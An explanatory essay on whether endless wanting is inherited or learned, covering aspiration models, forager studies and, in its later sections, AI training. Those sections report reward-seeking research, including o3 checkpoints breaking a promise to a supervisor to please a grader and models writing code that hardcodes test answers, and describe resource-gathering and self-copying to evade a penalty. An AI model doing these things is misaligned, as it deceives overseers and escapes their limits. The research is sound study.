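With very many lines, an outcome's value becomes its percentile among the outcomes she usually meets. This is the income-rank formula again, but it compares the outcome with her own experience, without involving other people. When harvests improve steadily, the lines lag behind, so each day's harvest tends to look good. The model therefore predicts that people will enjoy a rising income more than a flat one.

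Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They assume that happiness has a floor and a ceiling, here 0 and 1, and that people can't rank two options whose expected happiness is too close. Suppose a forager can search one of two groves, which yield 10 and 9 fruit on average, and each yield varies by luck with a standard deviation of 2. If happiness rises evenly from 0 with no fruit to 1 with a hundred, expected happiness differs by only 0.01 between the groves. If happiness instead jumps from 0 to 1 when the harvest reaches a benchmark, the difference depends on where the benchmark lies.

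| Benchmark | Expected happiness, better grove | Expected happiness, worse grove | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 fruit | 0.994 | 0.977 | 0.017 |
| 10 fruit | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 15 fruit | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

A forager who can't detect differences below 0.05 will reliably choose the better grove only if her benchmark is 10. Rayo and Becker prove that, as the smallest detectable difference shrinks towards zero, the best benchmark approaches the harvest she can expect when she chooses well. With that benchmark, she will be disappointed about half the time, however rich the grove.

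The benchmark has to follow her opportunities. If her luck tends to persist from year to year, last year's harvest is a good guide. If the weather affects everyone, her neighbours' harvests are informative too. When both are true, the rule becomes

benchmark = own last harvest + change in neighbours' average harvest.

Suppose she gathered 10 last year, and this year her neighbours' average rises from 10 to 12. Her benchmark is 12, so another harvest of 10 disappoints her. If nothing changes the year after, the benchmark falls back to 10, because her neighbours' advantage is no longer new. Rayo and Becker thus derive both habituation and comparison with neighbours from one principle. They also predict that people get used to having richer neighbours, which the simple relative-income formula does not predict.

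However, the model assumes non-satiation rather than deriving it. It takes as given that more output always helps a person reproduce, and solves for the best way to motivate them to get it. That assumption is reasonable for allies or stored food over some range, but false for water. The moving benchmark explains why success doesn't bring lasting contentment, but not why the pursuit is endless.

Robson and Samuelson (2010), in *The Evolution of Decision and Experienced Utilities*, offer a related model of why people might not notice that contentment fades. They argue that selection may have favoured people who overestimate how much they will enjoy what they choose. If so, disappointment after a promotion is not evidence that the desire for it was learned.

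### Simulated agents with aspirations

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested whether comparison also helps an agent that is still learning about its surroundings. They simulated simple agents that learned by trial and error from the reward

w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q) + w₃ × (r − ρ).

Here r is the objective reward, such as 1 for reaching food, Q is the value the agent has learned to expect from the action, ρ is an aspiration level, and the w's are weights between 0 and 1. The researchers searched for the weights and aspiration level that led agents to collect the most objective reward.

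The agents lived on a grid of 49 squares with walls, food, poison and traps. The table shows the average objective reward of the best agent of each kind.

| World | Objective only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put and the agent can stay with it | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Eating sends the agent to a random square | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
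| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison helped because it made agents explore. With an aspiration of 0.95, an empty square gives a reward of −0.95, so the agent leaves it for squares it hasn't tried, which it still values at 0. An agent with no aspiration values every empty square at 0 and wanders until it happens to find the food.

Comparison also helped agents leave a square once its food was gone. An agent that gets a reward of 1 at every step and discounts the future by 1 percent a step comes to value the food square at up to 100. When the food disappears, that value falls slowly. An agent that compares the same reward with an aspiration of 0.95 gets only 0.05 a step and values the square at no more than 5, so it soon searches elsewhere.

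Setting the aspiration too high harmed the agents. On a larger grid of 169 squares, where food was harder to find, some comparing agents began to avoid food because eating sent them back to a starting square they had learned to value little. They took three steps to reach food that was one step away. In a simplified version of this world, cutting the aspiration by 10 percent halfway through life raised the average total from 132 to 145. When agents chose between ten slot machines that paid almost the same, the comparing agents earned no more than the others, and their own reward signal was constantly lower.

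In the first world in the table, the comparing agent eventually stopped searching. Its best aspiration was 0.9 and food was worth 1, so once it found the food it exceeded its aspiration and stayed there. Comparison with an attainable standard can therefore produce something like contentment.

Ever-rising aspirations helped in only one simulated world, where the payouts of ten slot machines drifted at random. The most successful agent there began with an aspiration of 1.5 and raised it by 0.005 at each of 5,000 steps, to about 26.5, although its average payout was about 7. It earned 7 percent more than the agent that used objective reward alone, while its reward signal kept falling. Dubey and colleagues liken this to wanting without liking.

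These agents could never satiate, because each unit of reward counted as much as the last. They also didn't compare themselves with one another, since the researchers set their aspirations. Comparison wasn't always the best way to explore, either. With ten stable slot machines of clearly different quality, an algorithm that tracks its own uncertainty earned 4,876, slightly more than the 4,796 of the best comparing agent. The simulations are good evidence that a simple learner can benefit from being hard to please, but weaker evidence that people evolved to be hard to please for this reason.

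### People who own little

The learning account predicts that people without money or storage will be easier to satisfy. In *The Original Affluent Society*, the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that hunter-gatherers were affluent in their own way, because they met their wants by wanting little rather than by producing a lot. He drew on Richard Lee's fieldwork in the 1960s among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, who spent only about 15 hours a week getting food.

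Critics have disputed both the leisure and the affluence attributed to hunter-gatherers. Lee's own later figures, which included housework and toolmaking, came to more than 40 hours of work a week. David Kaplan's *The Darker Side of the "Original Affluent Society"* (2000) cites evidence of hunger and high infant mortality.

More fundamentally, owning little doesn't show that a person wants little. People who often move camp have to carry whatever they own. Nicolas Peterson's *Demand Sharing* (1993) describes how foragers are also expected to hand over what others ask for, so anyone who saves is mostly saving for other people. They might keep more if they could. In an experiment in Kenyan farming villages, Pamela Jakiela and Owen Ozier (2016) found that some women gave up part of their expected earnings to hide money from their relatives.

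Many foraging societies also work hard to stop anyone from dominating. Ju/'hoansi hunters belittle one another's kills to keep successful hunters from becoming arrogant. Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that such equality depends on the group acting together against would-be leaders. These customs support the rank account better than the learning account, because a community would hardly need them if nobody wanted to be above the rest.

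Attitudes to possessions seem to change with exposure to markets. In a 2014 experiment, Coren Apicella and colleagues gave Hadza foragers in Tanzania one of two similar items and offered to swap it for the other. Those in remote camps swapped about half the time, as they would if owning the item made no difference. Those who had more contact with markets swapped only about a quarter of the time. The experiment measured reluctance to give up a possession, not desire for more, but it shows that at least one economic habit isn't universal.

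### Satisfied on a thousand dollars a year

Surveys offer another test. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 2,966 people at 19 sites around the world. Most of the communities had an estimated income below $1,000 a person, and more than a third of households received no cash during the study. Average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10. Four sites averaged above 8, as high as in the richest countries, and the lowest site average was 5.1.

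Some of the gap between these communities and poor countries may come from the wording of the questions. Galbraith and colleagues asked people how satisfied they were with their lives, whereas Gallup asks them to place their lives on a ladder. In recent surveys of the same countries, answers to the satisfaction question were about a point higher. Results also vary across surveys. *Happy just because* found satisfaction only slightly above neutral in three Indigenous societies, but *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* cites earlier reports of high wellbeing among Inuit, Maasai and Amish people, with the most traditional Maasai the most satisfied.

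These results show that people can be satisfied with very little money, which counts against the view that human happiness depends on high consumption. They don't show that such people want no more of it, since a person who rates life at 8 because of family and friends may still want more money. Satisfaction still rose with the logarithm of income across the 19 sites, about as steeply as it does across countries. Individual wealth explained only about 5 percent of the differences in satisfaction between people, and the village they lived in explained much more.

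### Advertising and materialism

If people learn to want more, their wants should change faster than their genes can. In *Generational Changes in Materialism and Work Centrality, 1976–2007* (2013), Jean Twenge and Tim Kasser found that American school-leavers came to care more about money and expensive possessions between the mid-1970s and the late 1980s, and materialism then stayed high. Over the same decades, they became less keen to work hard. Materialism was higher when advertising made up a larger share of the economy, though many other things also changed in those years.

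Studies that follow individual children over time are more convincing. Suzanna Opree and colleagues (2014) surveyed 466 Dutch children aged eight to eleven twice, a year apart. Those who saw more advertising at the start became more materialistic, apparently because they wanted the advertised products. This is good evidence that culture can strengthen material wants, but it doesn't show that children who learn to want a particular toy also learn to want without limit.

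Differences between countries are also consistent with non-satiation being partly learned. In Bain and Bongiorno's lottery, the share of people who chose the largest prize varied widely between countries, but did not vary with their level of development. This suggests that money and markets alone do not make wants endless, since the most commercial societies should then have had the most insatiable people.

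### What children mind

Rayo and Becker regard habituation and comparison as innate because both appear in young children and in every known culture. Later experiments partly support this. In *The Ontogeny of Fairness in Seven Societies* (2015), Peter Blake, Katherine McAuliffe and colleagues let one child in each of 866 pairs accept or reject a division of sweets. If the child rejected it, neither got any. In all seven societies, children came to reject divisions that gave them less than their partner. Older children also rejected divisions that gave them more, but only in three of the societies.

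Children almost everywhere seem to come to dislike having less than others, while discomfort at having more depends more on culture. Some young children even seek an advantage. In *Anti-Equality* (2014), Mark Sheskin, Paul Bloom and Karen Wynn found that five- and six-year-olds would take fewer prizes if another child then got even fewer. Older children tended to prefer fair or generous divisions. The desire to be ahead therefore appears early enough that it could be partly inherited, though training can also change it. But all these children had lived among people who compare themselves with others, and most had encountered money, so the experiments can't rule out early learning.

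Most plausibly, people inherit a tendency to compare themselves with others and learn what to compare. Tsimane men gain prestige through hunting and oratory, and now also through skills for dealing with markets and towns. BaYaka men can gain it by being popular recipients of gifts. Where people use money, they learn to value it much as the pigeons learned to value tokens, and then compare how much they have. Whether people satiate depends partly on how far the standard they learn can rise. A hunter can bring home only so much meat, and it spoils, but money in a bank keeps indefinitely and the balance can always be larger.

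Researchers could separate the accounts by following communities as money is introduced, asking people beforehand how many animals, tools or gifts would be enough. If open-ended wanting is learned, most people should name a limit at first and stop naming one as they come to use money. If people inherit a tendency to compare, they should want more than their neighbours from the start, and only what they compare should change, from goats to cash. Researchers would need a different test to separate a desire for rank from general comparison. Some people would improve on their own past results, while others would improve equally but also overtake a rival. If only those who overtake someone keep striving, the motive is rank.

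## What carries over to trained AI systems

Some of the human mechanisms have rough counterparts in the training of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, although the model has no ancestors who competed for rank and no body that runs short of water. Developers first train the model to predict enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people. They then use reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

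| Human mechanism | Nearest counterpart in training |
|---|---|
| Bodily needs | None, unless a designer programs them |
| Learned value of money | A score that many tasks share |
| Means that become ends | Aiming at the score instead of the task |
| Comparison with others | Scores measured against other attempts |
| Competition for scarce places | Games against opponents that improve |

Game-playing programs are the clearest case of competition. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Every win for one side was a loss for the other, so its average score stayed at one half however strong it became, just as the average rank in a group stays fixed. Such training can keep improving a program's play for a very long time, but the program doesn't look for another opponent when training ends.

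### What models pick up from human writing

People often write about getting rich and getting ahead, so a model trained on their text can at least imitate those ambitions. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues asked language models many multiple-choice questions and found that larger models more often gave answers expressing a wish to acquire resources. Like a person's high score on a greed questionnaire, these answers don't show a willingness to give anything up to get the resources.

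In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), Seungpil Lee and colleagues had models play simulated slot machines that lost money on average. The models went bankrupt more often when they could choose their own bets and target winnings. The money was imaginary, and the models may have shown this apparently human weakness only because they were continuing a gambler's story the way such stories usually go.

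Text could also affect behaviour less directly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that text about AI systems seen early in training influences a model's later behaviour, and that further training weakens this influence without removing it. A model trained on many stories about power-hungry machines might therefore act a little more like them. This finding doesn't establish whether text about human ambition has a similar effect.

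There is little direct evidence that models value money or standing. Researchers could get better evidence by letting a model keep real money or computing time at the expense of its assigned task, then raising the amount until it stopped taking more. This would cover the first two tests of satiation, whether the model still wants more and whether it still makes an effort to get it. The third test, whether more still improves wellbeing, makes sense only if models have wellbeing.

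### The score as a kind of money

A training score resembles a generalized reinforcer such as money because it can reward success at many different tasks, such as writing a correct proof, a working program or a polite answer. But unlike money, a score can't be saved and spent later, and the model may never see it. Training uses the score to change the model, so a model can learn to get high scores without having any notion of a score.

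Some training methods also make the score relative. In group relative policy optimization, a common method for training models on mathematics, the model answers the same problem several times, and training compares the answers:

training signal = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a model answers a problem eight times, and a correct answer scores 1. If two answers are correct, each of them gets a signal of 1.73. If six are correct, each gets 0.58. If all eight are correct, every answer is average, so the signal is zero and the model learns nothing more from that problem. Developers then have to supply harder problems.

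As with the relative coding in monkeys' neurons, rescaling alone doesn't make the pursuit endless, because the pressure to improve continues only if somebody keeps raising the standard.

### Models that side with the grader

A model might also come to aim for the score itself, which researchers call reward-seeking, much as Mill's miser came to want money more than the things it buys. This is hard to detect because a model that aims for a high score and one that aims to do good work behave the same way whenever the grader rewards good work.

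In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders. They used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. They trained two versions of each copy on invented documents. One version's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's swapped these preferences. They then gave each version a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

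| Stage of training | Broke promise if grader rewarded finishing | Broke promise if grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The leadership's supposed preference was always the opposite of the grader's, so a model that followed the leadership would have shown the reverse pattern. The gap in the grader's favour grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

Across 14 coding tests of preferences with no moral weight, such as whether to use double quotation marks, the models also sided more with the grader as training went on. Their choices in conflicts between other authorities changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues tested another model, gpt-oss-120b, before and after training that taught it to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

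This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on what graders reward. But the result may depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, whose developers had published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo may have had too little of this training, or something particular to o3's training may matter. Models that the public uses also go through safety training, which the o3 copies had not.

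A model that seeks a high score from its grader could also be satiable. Many tasks have a top score, and according to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, the classic reward-seeker wants a high reward only on its current attempt. Such a model could be finished once it had full marks, like a taxi driver who stops work after reaching the day's target. Redwood Research argues that training could just as plausibly produce related motives. One of these, a desire to do better than any model that might replace it, would have no natural end.

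The behaviour of current AI systems doesn't fit any of these motives neatly. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that these systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to its tests, but it calls this misbehaviour somewhat incoherent. A model that cheats on a test needn't have a lasting desire for reward, just as a student who copies homework isn't necessarily obsessed with grades.

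### Why varied training might favour seeking reward

Reinforcement learning can spread a habit of thought that nobody set out to reward. Suppose that in 40 percent of its attempts a model reasons about what the grader wants, and that these attempts succeed 60 percent of the time, against 50 percent for the rest. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success, then

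next share = current share × its success rate / average success rate.

The average success rate is 54 percent, so the share rises from 40 to 44 percent after one round. After ten rounds it is about 80 percent. The share stops rising if the other attempts also begin to succeed 60 percent of the time.

The habit would spread in the same way if it tended to accompany success without causing it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested a fuller version of this formula, the Price equation from evolutionary biology, on a model learning to solve school mathematics problems. The traits were features of the model's internal activity. Those that were associated with high scores at the start tended to grow stronger, and the equation accurately described the changes over 20 training steps.

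Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, uses a similar framework to separate the pressures that make traits more or less common. It predicts that, for the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward.

The toy model in *Physics of RL* shows why this could happen. Suppose practising a task improves a habit specific to that task by one unit. It also improves the strategy of working out what the grader wants, by one unit on that task and a tenth of a unit on every other task. With one task, the habit and the strategy improve equally fast. With 50 tasks, the strategy improves 5.9 times as fast as the specific habit on each task, because it also benefits from practice on the other 49.

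The conclusion assumes that reward-seeking gives the model some advantage and transfers at least as well as ordinary skills. *Physics of RL* calls several of its assumptions unrealistic. One reader replied that arithmetic also transfers well between tasks and isn't reward-seeking, so varied training might mostly produce general competence. The reader also pointed out that the analysis leaves out how hard a skill is to learn. If working out what the grader rewards is useful only once a model knows how to do the task, the model might do better to keep improving at the task.

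### Resources for a limited goal

A system could also gather resources without valuing them for themselves or wanting a high score. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that resources help with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would all have a reason to acquire them. Money is useful to people who want different things for the same reason. Alexander Turner and colleagues gave a mathematical version of the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), proving that in many environments, keeping options open is best for most possible goals. Their theorem concerns agents that choose perfectly, so it does not directly cover trained systems, which choose imperfectly.

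Giving an AI system a goal with a limit doesn't remove the incentive to keep gathering resources. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a system whose goal is to make a million paperclips. It could never be completely certain that it had succeeded, so it might go on gathering resources to check its count.

How many resources the system would gather to make success more certain depends on how much expected value it loses by getting them. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and the system has a 1 percent chance of failure. Each unit of resources halves that chance, so the first unit adds 0.005 to the expected value, the second 0.0025 and the third 0.00125. If getting each unit reduces expected value by 0.001, the system stops after three. If the reduction is a thousandth as large, it stops after 13.

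If resources reduce the risk more slowly, the same fall in cost has a much larger effect on how much the system acquires. Suppose the chance of failure with n units is 1%/(n + 1). The system then stops after 2 units at the higher cost and after 99 at the lower cost. It would never stop only if resources cost nothing.

People who save for emergencies face the same calculation, but earning more takes time and tires them. A system that can easily run many copies of itself might take a great deal before more was no longer worth the effort. From outside, it would be hard to distinguish from a system that wanted resources without limit. Its goal would still be satiable, though, and making resources harder to get would restrain it.

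### The case for goals with targets

One proposed remedy is to give AI systems goals with a target amount, so that having too much is as bad as having too little. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) base this idea on the body's set-points. For money and other useful resources, they propose diminishing returns instead of a target.

A system with several targets also has a reason to divide its attention. If one goal is 4 units short and another is 1 unit short, the sum of the squared shortfalls is 17. A unit of effort reduces this sum by 7 if it goes to the first goal and by 1 if it goes to the second. If the system added the shortfalls without squaring them, a unit of effort would be worth the same on either goal, and the system could neglect one as long as the other still needed work.

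Critics reply that a target limits what a system aims for, but not how hard it works to make sure it succeeds. Suppose a designer gives the system a small penalty for effort, so that it puts 100 paperclips in a bin and doesn't build a fortress around them. The system could still copy its own program, remove the penalty from the copy and let the copy build the fortress. That would take the original system little effort and make the paperclips slightly safer.

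Supporters answer that a system with many goals would treat it as a loss if its copy damaged its other goals, and that it should build the same targets into anything it creates. This helps only if the goals cover the damage in question. A system with targets for paperclips, electricity use and noise still has no reason to prevent a fortress from blocking a public road. Supporters' criticism of the example is stronger. Someone who orders 100 paperclips usually means to take them away and use them, so the system shouldn't be trying to keep 100 in the bin forever.

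### Two language models that had to hold a level

Pihlakas and Kuriakose also tested whether language models can keep to a target given in their instructions. They used GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, small models released in 2024, and ran ten 100-step trials with each model on each of four tasks. At every step the model received the rules, its past actions and its rewards, and replied with one or two numbers.

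In the simplest task, each of two models had to keep a level close to a target while random changes moved it up and down. The model could raise the level but not lower it, so it had to wait when the level was too high. Both models mostly succeeded, which suggests that they can treat an amount as enough.

With two independent levels to hold, the models often started well and then drifted from the targets. In one trial GPT-4o mini kept both levels near their targets for about 40 steps, then kept raising one of them until it was more than 220 units too high. In another it raised one level by larger and larger amounts, eventually by 325 units in a single step. By then the level was 10,984 units above its target, and the step earned 325 points for consumption and a penalty of almost 110,000.

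Another task involved two running totals, with diminishing returns on each and a penalty for imbalance. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten of its units into the same total at every step from the eleventh on. By the last step, ten more units there added 0.9 points, compared with the 6.3 they would have added in the other total, and the penalty for imbalance was 460 points a step. Explicitly telling the models to balance the totals improved their performance but didn't prevent such failures.

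In the fourth task, harvesting a resource that grows back, Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, while GPT-4o mini often took too little and fell into a cycle of 2, 3 and 4 units.

That cycle supports one explanation Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider, that the models copy their own earlier answers. In the two-level task, the amounts also rose by 5 at a time, as if the model were continuing a number sequence. If so, what looked like greed had nothing to do with wanting more. Researchers could check by hiding the past actions and showing only the current levels, which are all a model needs to choose well. If the drift disappeared, copying would be the likely cause.

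Pihlakas and Kuriakose sorted the failures by reading the logs and reported no failure rates, so the striking trials may not be typical. Both models are also far behind those of late 2026, which can carry out much longer tasks. Only a rerun could show whether the drift persists in the newer models.

### A button that removes the need

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a small neural network agent that learned by trial and error, with a reward based on relieving its needs. The agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid within 640 steps. Reaching the goal earned a reward of up to 1. The agent also had three needs that grew over time. Seeing something new relieved the first, picking up an object the second, and opening or closing a door the third.

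Each of the three needs started at 0.5, so the drive, the sum of their squares, started at 0.75. Every later rise in the drive counted as a punishment, so no agent could get a total reward of more than 0.75 from its needs in an episode. Some agents had an extra action that reset all three needs to zero, like a pill that removes hunger without providing food.

Agents learned to solve the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset and in 2 of 80 with it. On a second task, they succeeded in 20 of 20 runs without the reset and in 0 of 20 with it.

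Metoyer describes these agents as having failed to learn the task, rather than as having learned to tamper with their reward. They earned about 0.7, and an agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75. An agent that pressed the reset once or twice and then went to the goal could earn at least 1.46 on every layout Metoyer checked, so the failing agents weren't giving up the goal for a higher reward. Their choices also stayed close to random. They pressed the reset on 6 to 27 percent of steps, compared with 14 percent for an agent choosing at random among the seven actions.

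Perhaps the occasional presses kept the needs so low that picking up the key brought little relief, removing the small rewards that lead an agent towards the goal. This can't be the whole explanation, because in one setting agents with no needs solved the task in 11 of 20 runs, while agents with needs and a reset solved it in 1 of 20. Agents did much better when pressing the reset carried a penalty than when it carried no penalty. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 runs succeeded, and with a penalty of 0.1, all 20 did.

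Agents without a reset sometimes failed in another way when their needs returned quickly. They kept dropping the key and picking it up again, relieving one need while the other two stayed near their maximum. No agents did this when an empty need took 160 steps to refill, but 18 of 20 did when it took 30. The habit lowered their total reward. It disappeared when Metoyer switched off a training step that rescales results relative to one another, so in this case relative scoring helped to produce a pointless pursuit. On the second task, the habit appeared early in training and then faded.

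For comparison, Metoyer gave other agents a fixed bonus for each event, not tied to any need and with no limit. All 20 learned to exploit it repeatedly, even without the rescaling, picking up the key about 297 times an episode. Repeating the event did earn more reward, and only the time limit stopped them. A bounded reward removes the incentive for this kind of behaviour, but it doesn't ensure that an agent will learn anything more useful.

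These agents were not trained on text and learned each task from scratch. A language model might infer from the rules that reaching the goal earns more reward, or it might find cleverer uses for the reset. Experiments on small grids can't show which it would do.

Metoyer had designed the needs by hand, and a better design might have avoided the problem. In a follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a program searched for a good reward by varying how much each of four needs mattered, how much each event relieved that need and how fast the need returned. The resulting reward gave no protection against a reset action that was absent during the search.
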